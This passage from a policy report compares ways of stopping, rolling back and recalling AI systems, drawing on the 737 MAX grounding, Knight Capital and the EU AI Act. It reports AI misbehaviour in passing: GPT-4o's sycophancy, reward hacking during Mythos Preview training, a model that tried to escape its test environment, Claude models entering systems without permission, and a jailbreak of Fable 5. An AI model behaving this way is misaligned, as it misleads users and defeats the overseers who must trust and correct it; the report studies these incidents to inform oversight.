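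| What justifies it | Conditions in the developer's own written protocol | One of the listed incidents |
| How a company can object | In court | A petition within 48 hours, which the Secretary must decide in five days, then court review |
| Present status | Vetoed in 2024 | Introduced in July 2026, not enacted |

A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for lacking the required switch and up to $20 million a day for defying an order, Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify affected users when practicable and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would have to give Congress the reasons for each order.

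The first appeal goes to the same Secretary who gave the order, and under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the order stays in force during the appeal. Keeping it in force makes sense in an emergency, because a dangerous system could do its damage before the appeal is decided. According to PolicyRisk, the company then has 60 days to seek court review, but this filing deadline does not require the court to rule quickly, so a company with a strong case could still lose months of business.

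The bill would probably have covered the agents' attack on Hugging Face as a loss of control, but it might well have excluded the Fable 5 bypass, in which a person got a model to misbehave and nobody was hurt. An administration that wanted to act on the bypass could have used export law again, unless Congress also limited that power.

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (October 2026), Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier warn that lawmakers want kill switches while it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act answers the first question and part of the other two. But it leaves much of the difficulty to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which must work out which companies, models and incidents the Act covers.

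In August, Lieu called for Congress to pass the bill this year (Lieu office, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Otherwise, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, from grounding to return

Aviation regulators have had longer than AI regulators to work out how a stop should end. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots how to respond while Boeing worked on a repair. That December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a repair the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the planes keep flying.

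On March 10, 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day and the European Union the day after. The FAA said on March 12 that it had no basis for a grounding, then ordered one on March 13, citing evidence from the crash site and satellite data that linked the two flights. Its order banned passenger flights, but airlines could get permission to move empty aircraft for storage or repair.

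China could ground the Boeing 737 MAX without waiting for the FAA, because each country controls its own airspace. The FAA had the most information about Boeing but was among the last regulators to act. Having several authorities makes it less likely that everyone acts too late, although it also gives more people the chance to order a needless stop.

The return took 20 months in the United States:

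1. Investigators established what had caused the crashes, and a panel from ten aviation authorities examined how the FAA had approved the software.
2. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compared two sensors and could no longer overpower the pilots.
3. FAA pilots tested the repaired aircraft in flight, and crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union tried out the new training.
4. The FAA published the proposed repairs and took comments from the public.
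5. On November 18, 2020, it lifted the order. Each aircraft still needed new software, changes to its wiring, a sensor test and a test flight, and pilots had to train in a simulator.
6. Airlines resumed passenger flights gradually, starting in the United States on December 29. The European Union gave its approval in January 2021 after its own review, and Chinese airlines waited until January 2023.

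The grounding of the 737 MAX cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, and airlines had to cancel thousands of flights. The process was not fully open. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS before the crashes. Outsiders could comment on the repair, but they could not inspect all the evidence that it worked. When the passenger group Flyers Rights sought the technical documents behind the plane's return to service so that independent experts could check them, a federal appeals court let the FAA keep them confidential.

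### The Gulf drilling moratorium

The 737 MAX order covered one model of aircraft with a known kind of fault, but in 2010 the US government stopped a whole activity after a single accident. The Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, killing 11 workers. On May 28, with oil still flowing from the well, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended new deepwater drilling for six months. The order halted work at 33 rigs in water deeper than 500 feet.

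Companies that supplied the rigs sued. On June 22, Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium, finding that the government had not explained why the failure of one rig meant all the others were dangerous. Salazar had relied on a safety report that implied outside engineers had endorsed the moratorium. Several of them objected that they had reviewed only the safety recommendations. The department's inspector general later traced the false impression to White House edits.

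An appeals court refused to put Feldman's ruling on hold, but drilling didn't resume. On July 12, Salazar issued a second moratorium, which he explained at greater length and which defined the halted drilling by type of equipment. He lifted it on October 12 for companies that met new safety rules. Regulators didn't issue the first permit for a well of the kind it had halted until February 28, 2011, because companies first had to show that they could contain a blowout.

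A stop can continue in another form after a court blocks the original order, and work may not resume until months after the stop officially ends. In September 2010, the government estimated that the deepwater drilling moratorium would temporarily eliminate 8,000 to 12,000 jobs in the Gulf region, about half its earlier internal estimate. Those workers had not caused the spill, but nobody knew at first why the rig's safety equipment had failed, and a second blowout would have come while most of the available ships and crews were busy with the first.

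Critics of the two American stops made opposite complaints. The drilling companies said the moratorium punished everyone for one company's failure, while Just Security asked why Commerce had singled out Anthropic when other models might have the same weakness. The remedy for both is to name the dangerous feature and stop every system that has it, whether that means one system or twenty from different providers.

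### Stopping too late and stopping wrongly

How much evidence a regulator should require depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm that a stop would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of stopping. A stop is worth its cost when:

*p* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *H*

Suppose stopping a system costs its users €1 million a day, and the accident it might cause would cost €50 million. A one-day stop makes sense if the probability of the accident is above 2%, a ten-day stop if it is above 20%, and a 25-day stop if it is above 50%. An official could reasonably halt the system on a credible warning, but should need much better evidence to keep it off for a month.

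This is a good argument for short emergency orders that expire unless the official renews them with stronger evidence. The argument assumes that the feared harm is a single event. If harm mounts every day, as with a triage tool that misjudges patients, a longer stop also prevents more harm, so the required probability need not rise. The formula also adds up losses without distinguishing who bears them. Patients may bear the risk of a faulty tool while the hospital bears the losses from switching it off, and the hospital will be tempted to count only its own losses.

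A fault in the 737 MAX could kill hundreds of people, and airlines could use other aircraft for some flights. Even a modest probability of a fault shared across the fleet would therefore have justified a short grounding after the first crash. The case for stopping Fable 5 was weaker on the public evidence, since attackers could get the same help from other models. But the government may have had undisclosed evidence, and because the order was secret, outsiders cannot work out the corresponding probability for Fable 5.

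Officials may also want a stop for reasons unrelated to safety. In February and March 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. According to TechRound, a federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. After the government submitted its justification, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the record "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

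This history does not prove that the June order was political. The evidence behind it came from Amazon, an Anthropic investor, and the government lifted the order within three weeks. Still, Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Axios's *They screwed us* (2026) cites sources who said that poor communication between Anthropic and the administration had contributed to the order. One person told Axios the result was a "de-facto licensing regime" in which companies would avoid crossing the White House.

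Misuse would be harder if the official had to publish a standard beforehand, apply it to every provider and give reasons for each order. If disclosing the reasons would help attackers, a judge could examine them in private. Rozenshtein notes that days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block dangerous models, together with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

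Evidence from people who depend on neither the provider nor the official would also help. Perez proposes giving regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right of access to the evidence needed to justify a stop. Without that right, a regulator has to rely on the provider's own tests or on whoever happens to call, as Amazon did. In September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. An agreement among companies would be quicker than a law, but the companies could also end it.

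A stop order can cut people off from a service they need, even when the order is well founded. The June order cut off security defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws before attackers did, so it may have weakened the security it was meant to protect. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary could instead slow a model down or limit some users' access. That would be useful where hospitals or banks depend on a model, provided that the company has built those controls and knows which customers should keep access.

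Some opponents think the switch itself is the greater danger, as in the Washington Examiner's July article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). One risk is that attackers could seize control of a switch and use it to shut down services across the country. That is a reason to require more than one person's approval for a full shutdown and to test the controls against attack. It is a weaker reason to have no switch, since a provider that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off, and attackers can already try to force a shutdown.

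### Conditions for resumption

The official who orders a stop should state what would end it. Otherwise the provider does not know what to repair, and the official can keep adding conditions. According to Perez, none of the 40 AI laws, standards and policies in the survey fully specifies when a stopped system may return.

The grounding of the 737 MAX suggests five conditions for returning a stopped AI system to service. Investigators should have found the cause, or at least narrowed it down enough to prevent a repeat. The provider should have fixed it, and somebody other than the provider should have tested the fix. The people who use the system should know what has changed. The system should then return in stages, with a plan for stopping it again.

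Fable 5's return met several of these requirements. Anthropic knew which technique had worked, built a classifier against it and let CAISI test the result. Selected organisations got Mythos 5 back before the public got Fable 5. But Commerce had not published the conditions in advance, and the public had to rely mainly on Anthropic for an account of the tests.

It is also harder to prove that a repair works for a language model than for MCAS. Engineers could define the sensor readings that had caused the crashes and check how the new software responded to them. But an attacker can rephrase a request to a language model in endless ways, so blocking one technique 99% of the time is little evidence that the model will block the next. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to bypasses. A regulator that demanded proof of perfect safety would therefore never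 let a model return to service. It could instead require that testers who had not seen the repair be unable to get anything more dangerous from the model than from models already on sale.

The official also has to decide what happens if the provider never meets the conditions. A temporary stop could then become permanent, and customers would need time to move their data and find a replacement. A fixed review date would force someone to extend the stop, ease it or retire the product. In the EU, regulators also have powers over systems and models already on the market.

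A system may work differently when it returns to service. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic acknowledged its new classifier would block more harmless requests during routine coding, and that some users complained within days that Fable 5 had become worse. If a hospital's triage tool returns with a new safeguard, the hospital should therefore test the tool on the hospital's own past cases before nurses rely on it again. If the safeguard blocks descriptions of overdoses because they resemble requests for dangerous information, the tool might give those patients no score.

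## Rollback to an earlier version

An operator that has halted a faulty system can often go back to the previous version while engineers fix the new one. Users lose the update's improvements but still have a system to use. A rollback can go wrong if the operator failed to save something the old version needs, or if the system's environment has changed since that version last ran.

### The procedure, step by step

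Suppose the hospital is about to install an update to its triage tool. A careful hospital prepares the way back first:

1. The engineers save the version now in use as one labelled set: the model, a record of its training data, its prompts (the written instructions it gets with each request), its settings, and the software that links it to other systems.
2. They decide which measurements will trigger a return. For example, they might go back if nurses overrule more than 4% of scores over two days, when the usual rate is 2%.
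3. They let the new version score a small share of patients, say 5%, while the old version scores the rest.
4. If a measurement crosses its limit, they send all patients to the old version. It is still running, so this takes minutes.
5. They verify the return. Every computer should show the old version's label, and a set of test patients should get the same scores as before the update.
6. They record who decided to go back, on what evidence, and which patients the new version had scored.

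The small share of patients in step 3 limits the harm a fault can do but delays the fault's discovery. If a fault affects a small fraction *p* of patients, a team needs about 3/*p* patients for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, or about 300 patients for a fault that affects one in 100. A hospital that sees 200 patients a day and gives 5% of them to the new version would need 30 days. Forty such hospitals that pooled their results would need less than one day. A real trial should run longer, because staff may not recognise the fault when it first appears.

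Comparing each version only with the one before it can hide a slow decline. If the hospital accepts any update that misses at most one more sepsis case in 100, five updates could add five missed cases in 100 without setting off the trigger. In guidance from December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that makers of AI medical devices test each modified version against both the original and the version just before it.

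A hospital that reaches the model over the internet can go back only if the provider keeps the old version running.

### Why the model alone is not enough

Suppose the hospital changed the link to its patient records when it installed version 3, so that temperatures now arrive in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. If the engineers restore only the model from version 1, it will treat a normal 98.6 as an impossible fever, and its scores will be useless even though the same model worked last month.

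Prompts cause subtler problems, because engineers often write them to correct the tendencies of one version. An instruction that offsets one model's tendency to rate patients as too urgent may make another model, without that tendency, rate them as not urgent enough. Filters have a similar weakness, because engineers choose the cut-off for blocking doubtful outputs based on one model's outputs. With another model, the same cut-off might let errors through or block good scores.

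Some systems also have a memory, a store of notes from earlier sessions that the software feeds back to the model. If the faulty version wrongly noted that a patient has no allergies, the restored version will keep using that note. Deleting every note written since the update would remove the correct ones too, so the engineers need to know which version wrote each note.

Connected tools can change as well. The old version may call a function that the tool's owner has since removed, or one that now does something different.

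### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model it has since retired. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

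The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal could reward flattery. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also found that ChatGPT's memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

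Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. That is a good reason to restore a whole earlier version instead of removing the one change that seems responsible for the fault. If a combination of changes caused it, the complete earlier version is the only one that anybody has seen working.

OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour before the release looked good. In an A/B test, which compares how two groups of users respond to two versions, the small group with the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Although some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, the company released it because of the favourable test results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

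A staged release could not have caught this fault with those measurements, because a rollback trigger based on ratings will never fire if flattery raises the ratings.

OpenAI watched early use for two days. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that apply to every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it started the full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back first, and chief executive Sam Altman said paying users would follow later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). ChatGPT had about 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash,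 explains what went wrong* (2025). Detection was again the longest of the three delays before a stop.

OpenAI then changed its release rules. Problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty can now block a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the user ratings look good. The company had previously used its tests for deception and hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) more to track progress than to block releases. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an optional trial phase for some updates. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to announce even small updates in future and list their known limitations.

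These rules improve release decisions more than they improve the ability to roll back. OpenAI did not publish a measurement that would trigger the next rollback or a time limit for completing one.

### Three days of training on Mythos Preview

Developers can also roll back a model during training. They save copies of the model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds and can resume from an earlier one. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had done this in February with Claude Mythos Preview, which it later released only to selected organisations. The rollback discarded three days of reinforcement learning.

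Anthropic had seen signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without properly doing the task. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even when the task had never mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic thinks the model had carried this habit over from training tasks that did mention one. The model also piled disclaimers onto its answers, which earned it more of a reward designed to encourage honesty.

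Anthropic resumed from a checkpoint that predated this behaviour and changed the training environments, the simulated settings where the model practises tasks. Without those changes, the model might well have learned the same habits again. In a later experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree.

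Rolling back was comparatively easy because Anthropic had not yet released the model and lost only three days of training. The hard part was noticing the fault early enough. Anthropic did not detect a tendency to reward hack in an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in training, when rolling back would have meant discarding far more work.

Saved checkpoints are little help if developers don't notice that they need to roll back, and detection remained imperfect after February. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In a September follow-up on the incidents in which Claude models had entered real computer systems without permission, Anthropic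 wrote that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

### How Knight Capital's rollback made things worse

In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, and it tried a rollback while the losses were mounting. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the trouble began with code that the firm had stopped using nine years before the incident.

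Knight used a program to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. The program ran on eight servers, all of which still held an abandoned function called Power Peg. Power Peg had once counted the shares it traded so that it would stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

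In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. It was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the order marker, or flag, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not have a second technician check the work.

The exchange's programme started on August 1. Seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its mechanism for stopping no longer worked. Knight's staff could not find the source of the problem, and in one attempt to fix it they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Flagged orders then switched on Power Peg on those servers too. If each server received an equal share of these orders, the proportion reaching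 the faulty code rose from one in eight to 100%.

The old code had done no harm in July because no orders carried the flag. By August some orders did, so restoring the old software was not enough. Knight would also have had to block the flagged orders or disconnect the program from the market. Disconnecting it would have been safer while nobody knew the cause, but the SEC found that technical staff had no clear guidance on when to do that.

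Installing the code in stages gave little protection, because the flagged orders all began on the same day. A small trial with real orders might have exposed the problem on the eighth server at a tolerable cost. Staff might also have found it by simply comparing the eight servers or following up on the 97 automatic emails that Knight's system sent them before the market opened. The emails mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

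### What a rollback leaves behind

Like a halt, a rollback does not cancel what the system has already done. Knight's program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, which left the firm with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion of short positions (sales of shares it did not own). Restoring an earlier version of the software could not have removed those positions.

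Returning an AI system to an earlier version does not undo the messages it has sent or the payments it has made. Records it has changed can be hard to fix, because restoring last week's backup also erases this week's correct entries. People who have downloaded a faulty version can also keep using it.

For the triage tool, the main remaining harm is to patients scored by version 3 during its three weeks in service. Some may have gone home with untreated infections. The FDA asks device makers whether they will rerun stored patient data on an updated model, and whether they plan to tell patients about clinically meaningful differences. After a rollback, a hospital could similarly rescore those patients with version 1 and have a doctor call anyone whose new score is more urgent. The engineers therefore need a list of the patients each version scored.

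The older version can also be more dangerous. An update often closes a security hole that attackers have since learned about, and a rollback reopens it. Behaviour can improve between versions too. Anthropic found that biased reasoning, which it had studied in connection with its models' unauthorised actions, had decreased across its production models over time. A customer who went back to an older Claude model to escape another fault would therefore probably get more biased reasoning.

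Safeguards create a similar conflict. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, it had a new classifier to block the technique that had alarmed the government. If Anthropic restored the June version with its original filters, it would bring back the vulnerability. The sensible course is to restore all the parts of the old version together, add later security repairs, and test the combination before releasing it to users. This takes longer than just switching versions, which is a reason to prepare and test the combination before an emergency.

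### Comparing a rollback, a patch and a suspension

The choice depends on how much harm each option does until a properly tested repair is ready. Suppose the hospital sees 200 patients a day and the repair will take ten days, so 2,000 patients will arrive in the meantime. Out of every 1,000 patients, version 3 seriously misjudges 15, version 1 misjudges 5, and nurses sorting patients by hand at short notice misjudge 10.

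The provider also offers a quick patch that would be ready after one day and has an even chance of working. If it works, the rate falls to 3 in 1,000, and if it fails, the rate stays at 15 without anyone noticing. The expected rate with the patch is therefore 9 in 1,000. Restoring version 1 takes half a day.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected serious misjudgements |
|---|---|---|
| Keep version 3 until the tested repair is ready | 2,000 × 0.015 | 30 |
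| Suspend the tool and sort by hand | 2,000 × 0.010 | 20 |
| Install the quick patch after one day | 200 × 0.015 + 1,800 × 0.009 | 19.2 |
| Roll back, with version 3 running until then | 100 × 0.015 + 1,900 × 0.005 | 11 |
| Suspend at once, then roll back | 100 × 0.010 + 1,900 × 0.005 | 10.5 |

The best choice here is to suspend the tool and then roll it back. The suspension prevents only half a misjudgement on average, so a hospital short of nurses might reasonably leave version 3 running for those twelve hours. The patch would need about an 88% chance of working to match a direct rollback, and few people can be that confident about a repair they wrote in a day.

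The ranking changes if version 1 is worse than the hospital thinks. Suppose a change in the records system has raised its misjudgement rate to 12 in 1,000. Suspending the tool and then rolling back would lead to 23.8 misjudgements (1 + 22.8), more than the 20 from sorting by hand. In general, once the tool is off, version 1 should return only if it does better than the nurses. The hospital can check this by running version 1 on recent patients before relying on it.

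A patch can still help until a rollback is complete. OpenAI's change to GPT-4o's system prompt took effect before the full rollback could, and it did not have to solve the whole problem. The table leaves out money and waiting times. Including them could strengthen the case for a rollback, since sorting by hand takes nurses away from other work.

### How far the rules require a rollback

None of the duties to suspend a system in the EU, Vietnam, South Korea or China requires an operator to keep an earlier version that it could restore. Perez found that none of the seven binding texts in the survey fully specifies what an operator must preserve when it stops a system.

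Under American law, a medical device manufacturer often needs new permission from the FDA before it makes a significant change to a device. The U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices* allows the change without a new application if it follows a plan that the agency has already approved. It also provides for performance requirements for such changes and for notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

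The FDA's advice on rollback comes from nonbinding guidance. In the December 2024 version, the FDA asks whether a manufacturer will have "criteria and/or a plan to roll-back an update", if applicable. It reissued the guidance in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) lists rollback plans among the things a manufacturer's monitoring should still cover.

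However, a manufacturer's plan has more force than the guidance. According to the FDA, departing from an authorised plan generally makes a device "adulterated and misbranded", and the agency can then seize the device or seek an injunction. A manufacturer that commits in its plan to restoring the old version when sensitivity falls below 90% presumably has to do so, but the FDA has no such commitment to enforce if the plan omits rollback. Manufacturers therefore have some reason to promise little, although the FDA can ask for more before it authorises the plan.

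American, Canadian and British regulators have also agreed on joint principles for these plans. The British medicines regulator, the MHRA, published its version as *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning enabled medical devices*. That version permits a rollback plan but does not require one, since it states that a plan "can include" ways to "detect and revert or stop" a change that fails its performance criteria.

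Financial law addresses rollback indirectly. The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to have controls and procedures reasonably designed to manage the risks of their trading systems. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule, partly because it lacked adequate controls for installing new code and adequate procedures for responding to incidents. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). The SEC criticised the firm for having no guidance on when to disconnect a system, but did not say that it should have had a better way to restore an earlier version.

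Voluntary texts mention rollback more directly. Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, gives a rollback plan as an example of what to document for handling failures. Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard requires teams to document how they would turn a feature off, and it also asks for a rollback plan. A hospital that buys a triage tool gets no right to the previous version from either document. It has to secure that right in its contract, which should also state how quickly the provider must restore the old version and whether the hospital can demand a rollback when the provider would prefer to patch.

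## Withdrawal and recall from the market

A hospital that goes back to version 1 of its triage tool protects its own patients, but forty other hospitals may still be running version 3. To stop version 3 from being used anywhere, the provider or a public authority has to act. Product safety law gives them two main ways to do this, withdrawal and recall.

### How product law reaches AI

The EU has long required the makers of toys, lifts and medical devices to check a product before selling it, and to correct it or take it back if it proves dangerous. National market surveillance authorities can step in if the maker fails to act. The AI Act extends this approach to software. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, calls the result a hybrid of product safety regulation and protection for fundamental rights. Product law places the main duties on manufacturers because they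 control the design, and the Act places many duties on AI providers for the same reason.

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's official online edition of the AI Act, defines both terms. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Once deployers have the system, recall is any measure that aims to return it to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. The EU's general law on market surveillance defines recall only as the return of a product. The AI Act needed broader wording because a hospital that "returns" software can keep a copy.

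The definitions of withdrawal and recall both depend on a measure's aim, whether or not it succeeds. A provider that writes to tell forty hospitals to switch off version 3 of its system has carried out a recall, even if three of them ignore the letter. Somebody therefore has to check how many copies are still running.

### A defective triage tool under the AI Act

Suppose the Act's high-risk rules already apply, and a hospital tells the provider that version 3 of its tool gives elderly patients with sepsis a score of 4. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". It must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers and importers. If the tool endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate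 the causes with the hospital and inform the authorities.

A provider can't escape this duty by leaving complaints unread, since having "reason to consider" that something is wrong is enough. But the provider chooses the remedy first, and will usually prefer a patch to a recall. It may also deny that the duty has arisen, because Article 20 is triggered by a breach of the Act, not by harm. If version 3 reaches the overall accuracy the provider declared, the provider could argue that there is nothing to correct.

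The authority then has to decide for itself. The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out the procedure:

1. An authority with sufficient reason to think that the tool presents a risk evaluates whether it complies with the Act. It pays particular attention to vulnerable groups.
2. If the tool does not comply, the authority orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which can be no later than 15 working days, or earlier if the law for that kind of product says so.
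3. If the problem extends beyond one country, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states. The provider must correct every affected copy it has supplied in the EU.
4. If the provider does not do enough in time, the authority bans, restricts, withdraws or recalls the tool in its own country.
5. The other authorities and the Commission have three months to object, or 30 days if the system is one that the Act prohibits. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified. If somebody does, the Commission decides.

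The deadline of fifteen working days in step 2 starts only after the evaluation, which has no time limit. If version 3 made an error about one patient a day in each of the forty hospitals, 840 more patients would be affected during those three weeks. The authority can set a shorter deadline, but general product law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond to a planned measure, except in urgent cases. Meanwhile, patients depend mainly on each hospital's duty to suspend the tool, which a hospital can do only if it knows about the fault.

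Two other articles cover cases outside this procedure. If the authority finds that version 3 complies with the Act but still endangers patients, it can use Article 82 (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 82*). The European Commission's *Article 83* covers systems that lack required items such as the CE marking (the maker's mark of conformity), technical documentation or an entry in the EU's database of high-risk systems.

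| | What the authority finds | What it requires | Time limit | When it can order a recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 79 | The tool presents a risk and breaks the Act | Correction, withdrawal or recall | At most 15 working days | At once |
| Article 82 | The tool complies but still presents a risk | All appropriate measures to remove the risk | Set by the authority, with no maximum | If nothing milder removes the risk |
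| Article 83 | The paperwork is missing or wrong | Completion of the paperwork | Set by the authority, with no maximum | If the provider still does not comply |

Article 82 prevents a provider from using compliance as a complete defence. This matters for AI because a tool can meet its accuracy target for patients overall and still fail one group badly. The Commission reviews every measure under this article, so a national authority cannot simply invent stricter rules for one company. Under Article 83, an authority could in principle take a safe tool off the market over a missing document. But it has to act proportionately, and without the documentation nobody outside the company can tell whether the tool is safe.

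### What applies now and what the Omnibus postponed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the provider's duty but not the authorities' powers:

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 20, for systems listed in Annex III, such as those for recruitment and emergency triage | December 2, 2027 |
| Article 20, for systems built into products under certain EU safety laws | August 2, 2028 |
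| Articles 79, 82 and 83 | August 2, 2026 |
| Article 93, on general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 |

For now, authorities have a procedure but few rules to apply it to. Articles 82 and 83 cover only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus also postponed the section that defines those systems, so an authority probably cannot use either article yet. Article 79 covers more, because a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024) extends its procedure to prohibited systems, and to systems that breach the Act's transparency rules and present a risk. An authority could therefore order the withdrawal of software that infers office workers' emotions, but not of a triage tool that fails to detect sepsis. Since December 2, 2026, it can also act against systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, because the Omnibus added both to the list of prohibited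 practices.

If the triage tool counts as a medical device, patients still have some protection during the delay, because EU medical device law already requires its maker to correct, withdraw or recall it. The delay matters more for systems without their own product law, such as software that ranks job applicants.

A provider that sells the first copy of a high-risk system before the new rules apply can go on selling the same design without meeting them. The exemption ends if the provider changes the design significantly, which could discourage repairs. A provider with a faulty old tool may prefer a small patch to a proper redesign that would make the whole Act apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

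The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the Commission's department for enforcing the Act, sole responsibility for most systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office can withdraw or recall such a system after notifying the national authorities concerned, and can fine a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day that it ignores an order. A national authority that suspects a problem can ask the AI Office to act but may wait up to four months to hear whether it will, which is slow for a procedure meant for dangerous products.

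### Recalling a general-purpose model

A fault in a general-purpose model can affect every product that companies build on it. Only the European Commission can enforce the EU AI Act's rules for these models. Under *Article 93* of the Act, it may request that a provider meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect the EU on a large scale. Article 93(1)(c), which covers withdrawal and recall, has no such condition. Read literally, it lets the Commission request the harshest measure without that evidence, subject only to the general test that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for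 a recall as for a milder measure.

The Act's definitions of withdrawal and recall also refer only to AI systems, not models. Both terms are clear enough for a model that runs on the provider's own servers, where a recall would cut off customers in the EU, but much less clear for one that people have downloaded.

*Article 101* allows the European Commission to fine a company that intentionally or negligently ignores a request under Article 93. The fine can be up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk up to €600 million. Article 93 does not let the Commission itself shut off the model. If a company kept its model on sale despite a fine, the Commission might do better to use its newer power over the company's own AI systems, which includes daily penalties.

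A formal recall would probably come late in the process. The AI Office can first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. Anthropic and the US government also negotiated the return of Fable 5, but without such a legal procedure.

Providers can also bind themselves in advance by signing the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models. In Commitment 4, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories promise to define which systemic risks are acceptable and to decide on that basis whether to proceed. Under Measure 4.2, in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), they proceed only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary,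 then add safeguards and assess the risks again.

Measure 4.2 goes further than most company policies because it covers models already on the market and includes recall as an option. But signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk, and a company can decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025. Article 93 applies whether or not a company has signed.

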